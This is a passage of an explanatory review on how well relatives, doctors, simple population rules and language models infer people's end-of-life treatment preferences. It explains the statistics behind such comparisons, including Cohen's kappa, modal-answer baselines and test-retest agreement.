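# How well human preferences can be inferred from proxies and behaviour, by people and by AI systems

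## What does it mean to infer a preference correctly?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from something other than that person's own answer. Families and doctors do it for patients who cannot speak, economists do it with purchase records, and AI systems do it whenever they guess what a user would like. For example, a 74-year-old woman is unconscious and on a ventilator after a stroke. Her doctors think recovery is unlikely and need to know whether to try to restart her heart if it stops. She left no written instructions, so they ask her daughter what her mother would want. The daughter's answer is an inference that nobody in the room can check.

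When a patient cannot make medical decisions, a surrogate, such as the patient's daughter, makes them. Under the rule of substituted judgement, she should choose what the patient would have chosen, rather than what she wants or thinks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of standards. If the patient wrote an advance directive, meaning instructions for future care, the surrogate follows it. Otherwise, she reconstructs the patient's choice from past decisions and values. If she knows too little to do that, or the patient never had the capacity to decide, she turns to the patient's best interests, which the law has traditionally read as what a reasonable person would want. Substituted judgement involves a claim about what a particular person would have chosen, and that claim can be wrong even if the decision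 seems wise.

### Preferences, questions and proxies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". The evaluation is comparative, so a patient who says that she wants to live has not yet ranked a year on a ventilator against an earlier death. It is also subjective, so she makes no mistake merely by preferring the option her doctors think worse. A preference in this sense is a person's ranking of options by what they want, and that ranking may differ from both what they say and what they do.

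A person's stated preference is what they say they want or would choose. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's actual choices. In the simplest version of this method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, if someone picks X when Y was available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. Some economists hold that preferences are just these patterns of choice. Their opponents reply that preferences are states of mind, so choices, which are actions, can only be evidence of them. The definition above reflects the opponents' view. The method is little help in the hospital case anyway, because the mother has never had to choose between resuscitation and death while in a coma.

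The alternative to inference is elicitation, which means asking the person, whether through plain questions, comparisons, dilemmas or a long interview. One elaborate form is the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary. A respondent might choose between two more years of life with constant pain and one more year with hardly any, then between other such pairs, until the analyst can estimate how much each feature matters. An advance directive is also elicitation, done while the person could still answer.

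A proxy is any stand-in for the person's own answer. The most familiar kind is someone who knows the patient, like the daughter. Statistics on similar people are another. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A clinician enters his circumstances and characteristics into a computer, which uses the preferences of similar people to estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics. If 90% of such men would decline them, Shalowitz and colleagues would count that as strong evidence that he would too. They concede that members of any group, however narrow, will differ in some cases, so physicians who rely on the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

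Past behaviour can also serve as a proxy. Perhaps the mother turned down an operation five years ago. Her refusal is evidence about her rather than about a group, but it needs interpreting, because she may have disliked invasive treatment or thought the operation would fail.

The newest kind of proxy is a model's prediction. Most recent work uses language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which can answer questions in ordinary language. A digital twin is a language model given data on one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions as the data. A twin's prediction can combine the other kinds of proxy, because the data may include a record of past behaviour and the model has also learned about people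 of the same age, education or religion. A correct prediction therefore does not show that the model has learned anything specific to the person.

### Scoring a proxy

Percentage agreement, the obvious way to score a proxy, can mislead. Researchers ask the person and the proxy separately, then count how often their answers match.

Suppose that 100 patients who can still speak for themselves say whether they would want resuscitation in some grave condition. Seventy refuse and 30 accept. A clerk who has never met them writes "refuse" on all 100 forms and is right 70 times. "Refuse" is the modal (most common) answer, and the clerk's 70% accuracy is the baseline that a predictor must beat. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks of this sort as predicting "without distinguishing among individuals".

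Now each patient's surrogate makes a prediction. Say that the surrogates, taken together, also answer "refuse" 70 times and are also right 70 times. Only one set of numbers fits:

| | Patient refuses | Patient accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "refuse" | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Surrogate predicts "accept" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The clerk and the surrogates are equally accurate, but the surrogates have identified 15 of the 30 patients who want resuscitation, while the clerk has identified none. When a surrogate predicts "accept", the chance that the patient accepts rises from 30% to 50%. When a surrogate predicts "refuse", the chance of refusal rises from 70% to about 79%. The clerk's forms don't change either chance.

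Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses this difference as a number. It corrects agreement for the matches that would turn up by chance. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two coins that someone flips together: they match about half the time, though neither has anything to do with the other. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

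$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if we shuffled the surrogates' predictions and assigned them to patients at random. The prediction and the patient's choice would both be "refuse" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both "accept" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.58. The surrogates' observed agreement of 0.70 exceeds that by 0.12, out of a possible 0.42, so kappa is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. Shuffling the clerk's predictions changes nothing, so the chance agreement is 0.70, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is zero. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't show whether a predictor knows anything about the individual patient.

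Kappa does not settle which predictor a hospital should prefer. If doctors followed the clerk, they would fail to resuscitate 30 people who wanted it and would resuscitate nobody against their wishes. If they followed the surrogates, they would make 15 mistakes of each kind. The total is the same, but few people would regard the two kinds of mistake as interchangeable. As a partial remedy, Kowalska and colleagues describe computing agreement separately for each answer. This means doubling the number of matches on that answer and dividing by the total number of times the two parties gave it. The surrogates then score 0.79 on "refuse" and 0.50 on "accept", while the clerk scores 0.82 and 0.

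Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 patients refuse, the surrogates predict "refuse" 95 times, and 92 of the 100 predictions are right. Chance agreement is now 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.16. If both patients and surrogates had split evenly, the same 92% would have given 0.84. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, encountered this "kappa paradox" and warned that their low kappas did not adequately reflect how far patients and surrogates agreed. Their warning is fair as far as agreement goes, but the low kappa in the altered example does reflect the surrogates' failure to identify four of the five patients who want resuscitation. It is safest to read kappa alongside the raw percentage and the split of answers, and not to compare kappas between groups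 whose splits differ a lot.

### Answers on a scale

Many questions have graded answers, so a prediction that is close should get partial credit. Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the distance between prediction and answer by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Someone who knows nothing about the individuals can still score well on this measure. If people's true answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale, predicting the exact middle for everybody scores 0.75 on average.

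Correlation across people is stricter than accuracy in one respect, because it tests whether the people predicted to give higher answers really do. It runs from −1 to 1. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A prediction from demographic facts alone might be 3 for both, one point off each time. A prediction from richer data might be 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time, so accuracy is the same, but the two people are now in the right order. The right order is enough for someone who wants to know which customers are likelier to buy, but the daughter's doctors need to know which side of a threshold one patient falls on.

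It also matters whether the correlation is across people or within one person. Psychologists who study how well people judge each other distinguish trait accuracy, which compares different people on one characteristic, from profile accuracy, which compares different characteristics within one person (*Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*). *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. Profiles are much easier to get right, because most people's profiles are similar. For example, nearly anyone would rather have antibiotics for a curable infection than spend years on a ventilator without awareness, so a stranger could rank the mother's likely answers to a list of such questions fairly well.

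*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a paper on first impressions, distinguishes normative accuracy, which a stranger can achieve by knowing what people are like on average, from distinctive accuracy, which requires knowledge of the particular person. Analysts separate the two by removing the average person's profile from the comparison. Tests of language models can make the same distinction with well-chosen baselines. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) compare a model given a person's social-media posts with the same model without the posts, and with values drawn from the general distribution of scores. Only improvement over both baselines can count as knowledge of the individual.

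### The person's own answer

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a predictor shouldn't have to match their answers perfectly. Test-retest agreement is how often people repeat their answers when researchers ask again later (after two weeks, in Park and colleagues' study). Suppose people repeat themselves 80% of the time and a model predicts their original answers 70% of the time. Researchers sometimes divide the second figure by the first and report a relative accuracy, here about 88%. This ratio makes the model look better than it is. If always guessing the most common answer is right 60% of the time, that method already has a relative accuracy of 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the 60% baseline and the 80% test-retest agreement the model closes, which here is half.

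Test-retest agreement is not a strict ceiling on prediction accuracy, either. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of saying "refuse" each time she is asked, independent of her other answers. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but someone who always predicts "refuse" will be right 90% of the time.

Calculating any of these scores requires an answer to compare the prediction with, and the mother on the ventilator can't give one. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that there is no way to determine what treatment patients want while they are incapacitated. Most researchers therefore put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still reply, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the replies. In one scenario, the person imagines being in a coma for months after a major stroke, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and says whether doctors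 should try to revive them if their heart stopped. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 articles on how well surrogates know a patient's wishes. In all but one, the researchers obtained those wishes through written cases or a structured questionnaire.

*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) derides studies that test whether surrogates can match patients' answers as "Newlywed Game" designs, after the American television quiz in which spouses guessed each other's replies. It objects that the preoccupation with matching answers has kept scholars from seeing how surrogates actually decide. The objection counts against treating accuracy as a surrogate's whole job, but it is still worth asking whether a daughter knows what her mother would say. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains that statisticians speak of validity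 when they compare a rater with a gold standard and of reliability when they compare two raters with each other. Studies of surrogates treat the patient's answer to a hypothetical question as the gold standard, but that answer is only a stated preference about a condition the patient has usually never been in, and the same patient may answer differently next month.

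## How accurately do relatives and doctors predict what a person would choose?

Relatives correctly predict a patient's treatment choices about two times in three. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reached this figure by pooling 16 studies, all of which asked patients and surrogates separately about the same hypothetical scenarios.

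Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, ran a typical study with 64 Swiss families. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient, in a separate room from the others. The patient imagined being in eight states of health, including a persistent vegetative state, and said whether they would want treatment for each of three life-threatening complications in each state. The other family members then tried to predict the patient's 24 answers without talking to each other.

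The 16 studies in the 2006 review covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, giving 19,526 comparisons. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice in 68% of them. Shalowitz and colleagues later noted that more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life, so most of the mistakes would have been grave. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient.

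### Which choices surrogates get wrong

Accuracy depends heavily on the scenario. Across the 24 scenarios studied by Frey and colleagues, families' predictions averaged 85% accuracy where more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, as with kidney failure. Accuracy averaged 70% where more than two-thirds refused it, as with a severe brain tumour, and 60% where patients were more evenly divided.

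Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. Frey and colleagues compare the families in their study with a coin toss, an easy standard because it is right only half the time. Someone who always gave the most common answer to each scenario would have been right at least two-thirds of the time in 16 scenarios and at least half the time in the other eight, or at least 60% overall. The chosen surrogates were right 68% of the time, so they did better than this by at most eight percentage points, and may not have done better at all.

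Another cause of the gap between 85% and 70% is a bias towards treatment. Frey and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the habit of favouring one answer when in doubt. Their surrogates could tell, better than chance, who wanted treatment and who didn't, but tended to answer "treat" when unsure. In the 1980s, Uhlmann and colleagues found the same bias among the spouses of elderly outpatients, who overestimated the patients' wish for resuscitation in all six decisions. Relatives may regard this as the safer mistake, since they can stop a treatment later but can't undo a death. However, it makes them more likely to keep someone alive against their wishes.

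Wendler, who co-wrote the 2006 review, remarked in *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* that the hardest scenarios are those that radically change the patient's mental state. Surrogates misjudge them, and patients themselves are unsure what they would want if they had Alzheimer's disease. A study of family carers of people with early dementia, by Dening and colleagues, supports this only in part. Clayton and colleagues report that these carers were right 51% of the time about treatment in the person's current health, 36% for a severe stroke with coma and 30% for cancer. Cancer need not alter a person's mental state, so the difficulty may lie in imagining any serious illness that has not happened yet. In *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2016), Dening and colleagues suggest that choices about current health are easier to predict because the situation is known. They add that carers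 usually have some experience of antibiotics, but less of resuscitation and tube feeding, where agreement was lower.

Across the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. Results ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from one experiment with 14 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates who had only heard a description of advanced dementia were right 33% of the time, while those who had watched a video of a patient with the condition were always right. The experiment is too small to support a conclusion, but it raises the possibility that some patients and surrogates disagree because they are picturing different illnesses.

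### How well partners think they know

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what people aged 50 and over in Switzerland believed about their partners with what the partners had said. The 667 respondents guessed, on a four-point scale, how important 11 things were to their partner at the end of life, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die. On average, they matched the partner's answer exactly on 5.1 of the 11 (46%). If the scale is reduced to "important" and "not important", the average rises to 8.6 (78%). This difference is a good reason not to compare percentages from studies with different answer formats.

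Respondents also answered three questions about treatment, this time with the option of saying they had no idea. They did best at predicting whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging measures if left incapacitated by an accident, stroke or heart attack, with little hope of recovery; 81.3% were right. But 94.6% of the people in the sample said they would forgo such measures, so a stranger who assumed this of everybody would have been right about 95% of the time. Even excluding those who had no idea, only about 91% of respondents were right.

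On the other two questions, 63.3% of the sample wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current health, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness in exchange for relief from unbearable symptoms. Giving the most common answer to all three questions would score about 2.2 points out of 3, while the partners averaged 1.9. Some of that gap comes from partners who said they didn't know, which is more useful to a doctor than a confident wrong answer.

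When Meier and colleagues asked people how well they knew their partner's wishes, more than 80% answered "rather well" or "very well". People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes "very well" were somewhat more accurate, scoring half a point higher, out of 3, than those who said "not very well" or "not at all". Yet among those who believed they knew their partner's wishes, up to 42% misjudged whether choosing the place of death mattered to their partner, about the same as in the whole sample. Meier and colleagues suspect that some couples filled in the questionnaire together, in which case the true accuracy would be even lower.

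### Doctors and nurses

Doctors seem to do slightly worse than relatives. Uhlmann and colleagues compared doctors with spouses on six decisions about resuscitation, with and without a ventilator, in three states of health. The doctors' predictions were no better than chance on five of the decisions, while the spouses' were no better than chance on three. The doctors underestimated how many patients would want resuscitation after a stroke or with chronic lung disease, but overestimated how many would want it in their current health.

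*Understanding of elderly patients' resuscitation preferences by physicians and nurses* (Uhlmann, Pearlman and Cain, 1989) reported that family doctors correctly predicted patients' preferences in 59% to 84% of cases, depending on the decision, and nurses in 53% to 78%. For most decisions, neither group was significantly more accurate than chance. Frey and colleagues put the accuracy of doctors in this early work at 65%, close to the 68% for relatives, but warn against comparing studies that used different scenarios.

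Seckler and colleagues (1991), in *Substituted judgment*, asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and in progressive dementia. Their doctors' and close relatives' predictions matched the patients' answers in 59% to 88% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, never rose above 0.3. Most patients wanted resuscitation in both situations, so a proxy could match many answers by assuming that every patient did. Yet 90% of patients thought their doctor would represent their wishes accurately, and 87% thought a family member would. Only 7% had ever discussed resuscitation with the doctor, and 16% with the relative.

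Doctors' orders can also differ from wishes that patients have already expressed. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with the patient's expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. This mismatch comes from failing to ask patients or to record their answers, so better prediction would not fix it.

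### Do conversations and directives help?

Survey results are mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. In a study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues summarise, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, studied 2,750 American couples in their mid-60s. Spouses misreported their partner's preference 13% of the time for a scenario of cognitive impairment and 26% for one of physical pain. The pattern was similar whether or not the couple had discussed end-of-life care, and whether or not the spouse had legal authority to decide.

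Surveys can't settle whether talking about dying makes predictions more accurate, because couples who talk about it may differ from other couples in other ways. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Every surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. Surrogates in the control group did this unaided, while those in the other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed. The directive covered specific scenarios in two of these groups and the patient's general values in the other two. In one group of each kind, the surrogate also discussed the directive with the patient.

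None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. Among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive, however, discussion made participants more comfortable and strengthened their sense that the surrogate understood. These are benefits for a family, but a surrogate who feels better informed but predicts no more accurately may be less likely to ask again.

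Ditto and colleagues tested whether directives teach surrogates what a patient would want. Doctors can also follow a directive as an instruction, without anyone having to predict the patient's choice. The trial's result does not count against that use, as long as the directive covers the situation that arises.

### Projection

Surrogates often have little evidence of what a patient would want. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a review of how people infer these preferences in practice, reports that they start with things the patient once said. When there are no such remarks, they use the patient's life history and personality, arguing, for example, that someone "would not have been able to deal with illness or disability". Surrogates and staff also interpret the patient's current movements and signs of pain as expressions of wishes. The surrogate's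 own view of what would be bearable can influence all of these inferences.

Psychologists use the term projection for attributing one's own wishes to someone else. To measure it, researchers ask surrogates what they would want for themselves and what they think the patient would want, then ask patients what they would want. If a surrogate's predictions match the surrogate's own wishes more closely than the patient's, the surrogate is probably projecting. Moorman and colleagues found this pattern among both husbands and wives in the American couples they studied.

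Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) recruited 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Riyadh for *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life from highest to lowest priority, once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would. On average, the predicted ranking correlated at 0.68 with the participant's own ranking and at 0.42 with the relative's real one. When the researchers controlled for the participant's own ranking, the correlation with the relative's real ranking fell to 0.26. They conclude that 38% of the predictive accuracy came from shared background.

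If the adjustment was an ordinary partial correlation, these averages imply that the two relatives' own rankings correlated at roughly 0.35. Participants' predictions correlated at 0.68 with their own rankings, so they assumed much more similarity than existed. They still knew something about their relatives beyond what they knew about themselves, because their predictions correlated at 0.42 with their relatives' actual rankings, whereas using their own rankings as predictions would have given about 0.35.

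The Riyadh participants were young and healthy, with an average age of 35. They all sorted the statements for themselves before predicting, so their own answers were fresh in their minds, which may have exaggerated the projection. Still, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) found something similar in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*. The 153 participants, who were aged 18 to 80 and in romantic relationships, predicted that their partner would decide much as they would themselves.

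Projection can be a reasonable way to guess a patient's wishes if the surrogate and the patient are similar enough. A daughter who shares her mother's religion, upbringing and experience of illness has good reason to treat her own reaction as evidence about her mother's. Take the 100 patients from the earlier example, of whom 70 refuse resuscitation and 30 accept it. Suppose that 70% of the surrogates would also refuse it for themselves, but that their wishes are unrelated to those of their own patients. If they report their own wishes, they will be right 58% of the time, which is worse than the clerk's 70%. But if each surrogate has an 80% chance of wanting the same thing as the patient, they will be right 80% of the time, which is better than the clerk.

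Projection fails for patients who differ from their surrogates, and those are the patients substituted judgement is meant to protect. A son who would want treatment for every extra week of life will predict correctly for a father who feels the same but wrongly for one who wants to be left in peace, and he may be equally sure in both cases.

Similarity may also explain an odd result in the Riyadh study, in which participants judged whether their relative would accept certain outcomes, such as living permanently in a nursing home. Siblings were right 67% of the time, spouses 55%, and parents and children 35%. Siblings belong to the same generation and usually grew up in the same home. The differences are uncertain, however, because there were only 30 pairs of each kind. Under Swiss law, as Frey and colleagues describe it, a patient's spouse is first in line to decide, and siblings come after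 adult children and parents.

Surrogates who know the patient's wishes may still not follow them. Older couples interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) said that decisions should respect the partner's wishes, but as surrogates they could not entirely set their own aside. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024) asked a national sample of Americans what a surrogate should do for hypothetical patients. For patients with dementia, respondents were more likely to favour comfort care even when the patient's directive asked for life-extending treatment, and for patients without dementia, they were more likely to favour life-extending treatment even when the directive asked for comfort care. Nicholas and colleagues therefore advise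 older adults to choose a surrogate whose preferences resemble their own. Projection, in which surrogates assume that the patient shares their preferences, would then also work in the patient's favour.

### Families deciding together

Combining several people's predictions often improves accuracy because their errors cancel out. Frey and colleagues tested whether this works for families. After predicting separately, the relatives discussed the patient's likely wishes and agreed on a joint answer to each scenario, which took some families as long as an hour and a half. The researchers also calculated the majority vote of the separate predictions.

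| Who predicts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One relative, picked at random | 67% |
| The surrogate whom the patient designated | 68% |
| The surrogate whom the law would appoint | 70% |
| The family, after discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |

The differences are too small to be reliable. Errors cancel only if they are reasonably independent, and relatives who have known the same person for years are likely to share misconceptions. One relative may also know something crucial, such as a remark the patient once made, and be outvoted by others who never heard it.

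Groups did have an advantage in the scenarios that divided the patients most evenly, where only the families that discussed or voted did better than chance at telling patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. Voting also removed the lean towards treatment, partly because the researchers counted ties as refusals. Ties made up 17% of the votes, and in the researchers' simulation, counting them as requests for treatment instead cut the accuracy of voting from 71% to 64%. It would therefore help a family that plans to vote to agree in advance on what a tie means.

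Group decisions may be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. In a separate survey by Frey and colleagues, people ranked a surrogate they chose themselves first, then a family discussion, then a family vote. They ranked all three above a decision by the doctor or by a legally appointed relative. Since accuracy hardly differed between the family methods, Frey and colleagues argue that the law should give more weight to how people want the decision made.

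### Partners and friends outside medicine

*Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making*, a review of decisions on behalf of others, concludes that people often choose differently for someone else than that person would have chosen. Medical choices may be unusually hard to predict, because most patients have never been in a coma and their relatives have never seen them make such choices. If that fully explained the errors, people who live together should predict each other's everyday tastes well, because they see each other choose all the time.

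Experiments on consumer tastes have found similar results. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, argued that familiarity can even make predictions less accurate, because people rely on what they already believe about their partner and make too little use of feedback about how the partner reacts to the products. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2011), in *Older but Not Wiser*, had younger and older couples predict each other's liking for dishes, films and kitchen designs. The older couples were less accurate, although they had been together for decades longer. The two groups also differed in age and generation, so the comparison doesn't show that any couple's knowledge declined, but it does show that decades together don't guarantee accuracy.

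*Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people and a simple recommender system predict which jokes someone will find funny. The recommender is a program that predicts a person's ratings from the ratings of many others. Friends, relatives and spouses saw how the person had rated a few jokes and then predicted the ratings of the rest. The recommender had the same few ratings and was more accurate, though it had no other information about the person and took no account of what the jokes said.

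## Can a model predict a patient's choice better than the family can?

A very simple model can match relatives at predicting treatment choices. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a preliminary version of what they called a population-based treatment indicator. In the full version, a computer would draw on the preferences of similar people, as in the example of the 70-year-old man with pneumonia, but the published data included too little about how preferences differ between groups. The preliminary version instead applies the same rule to every patient. It predicts that they will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they will refuse it if the chance is lower.

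The rule came from surveys of the American public. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many Americans want treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a state of health they find acceptable.

Shalowitz and colleagues applied the rule to scenarios from the studies in their 2006 review. They kept only scenarios that involved a life-saving treatment, described an outcome the surveys covered, and had figures for both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. Many of these scenarios described the odds only in phrases such as "unlikely". For these, the rule predicted refusal if the outlook sounded bad and acceptance if it sounded good, which left the researchers some room for judgement. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

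Surrogates averaged 68% across all the studies in the review, so these scenarios were easier than most. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that this is because many of them concerned the patient's current health or well-known conditions and treatments, such as coma and resuscitation. The comparison is still fair, because the rule and the surrogates were tested on the same scenarios. The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of patients who chose the most common answer. The surrogates knew the patients and could have beaten the rule by identifying those who would choose differently, but they wrongly predicted an uncommon choice as often as they correctly predicted one.

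Smucker and colleagues had similarly found in 2000 that the most common preferences predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did.

### Adding facts about the patient

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor (PPP). Wendler had also worked on the 2007 indicator. The PPP would need a large survey in which people give their age, sex, religion and so on, and say what treatment they would want in various hypothetical conditions. It would use the correlations between these facts and the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a young woman in a coma. If most young women of similar background would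 not want continued tube feeding in her condition, the PPP would predict, with a certain level of confidence, that she would not want it either.

Facts about the patient improve the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions less often than one might expect. Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of all patients, and that a share $p_g$ of its members want treatment. The best prediction for each group is its own most common answer, so the overall accuracy is

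$$A = \sum_g w_g \max(p_g,\, 1 - p_g)$$

Predicting the majority choice in each group is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer only if the majority in at least one group disagrees with the overall majority. Suppose half of all patients are over 70, and 63% of all patients want resuscitation. If 74% of the younger half and 52% of the older half want it, the best prediction is "yes" for both, and accuracy stays at 63%. If the shares are 80% and 46%, the best prediction for the older half becomes "no", and accuracy rises to 67%.

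Dividing patients into groups can matter even when it does not change the accuracy. A doctor who learns that only 52% of patients like hers want resuscitation has good reason to look for other evidence before acting, whereas the overall figure of 63% might have reassured her. It would therefore be better for a PPP to report the percentage than a verdict.

### The Swiss survey

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes the first PPP built with machine learning. Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, the same survey in which Meier and colleagues asked people about their partners' wishes. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The simplest used only demographic data, the clinical model used information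 that electronic health records are likely to contain, and the personalised model added richer information about the person's preferences.

Accuracy reached 70.6% in cross-validation, in which the researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. Starke and colleagues add that the models did at least as well as surrogates typically did in earlier studies, but that comparison is weaker because those studies mostly concerned much graver conditions.

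Whether 70.6% accuracy is good depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. Analyses of the Swiss survey give slightly different shares because they select and weight the participants differently. The share was 65.2% in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, 58.6% in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* and 63.3% among the couples whom Meier and colleagues studied. Predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation would therefore have been right about 59% to 65% of the time. The best model would make 16% to 29% fewer mistakes than that, depending on which share is closest to the truth for the 1,811 people.

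The partners' score was around 58%, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, from Code & Cure, a podcast hosted by an AI researcher and an emergency physician. Their account is second-hand, but other results from the survey make the figure plausible. *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2022) found that partners were right 62% of the time across three treatment questions, one of which was much easier than the question about resuscitation.

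The partners' score of 58%, which is lower than the clerk's, counts answers of "no idea" as failures. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27.3% of partners gave a wrong answer about resuscitation. If the same share of Starke and colleagues' partners were wrong, about 15% had no idea, and those who gave an answer were right about 68% of the time. Each "no idea" could also be replaced with the most common answer, as a hospital does when it resuscitates patients whose wishes nobody knows. If 63% of the patients whose partners had no idea wanted resuscitation, this would raise the partners' overall score to about 67%.

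| How the prediction is made | Correct about resuscitation |
|---|---|
| Partner, with "no idea" counted as wrong | about 58% |
| "Yes" for everybody | 59% to 65% |
| Partner, with "no idea" replaced by "yes" | about 67% (estimate) |
| Partner, leaving out those with no idea | about 68% (estimate) |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The model's advantage over partners shrinks from more than 12 percentage points to about three once the partners have the same default as the clerk. Three points could still matter across a health system, but a gap that size does not show that the model predicts patients' choices much better than their partners do.

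It is also unclear how much the personal information helped. According to Code & Cure, the demographic model scored above 60% and the personalised model above 70%. The demographic model may therefore be no better than the clerk. Yet the hosts report that age, sex and other demographic facts had the most influence on the predictions. Both could be true if the personalised model used many facts about a person's values and each helped only a little. Its data included people's answers about how important it was to them not to be a burden or not to die alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were. A hospital would have such answers for an unconscious patient only if someone had asked her earlier.

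### Language models given the patient's earlier answers

Language models can use a patient's answers to some questions to predict the answers to others. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, using data from a discrete choice experiment about cancer. Each of the experiment's 48 questions offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy when every patient's sample came from the same 28 questions, and 69.9% when the researchers picked the questions at random.

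The researchers also varied the number of sample questions. With five, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten, it was right 64% of the time, and adding more helped little. It did better where the two treatments differed more obviously, which suggests that some of its successes came from questions that most patients would answer the same way. A model of the average patient's choices would therefore be a harder and more informative baseline than chance.

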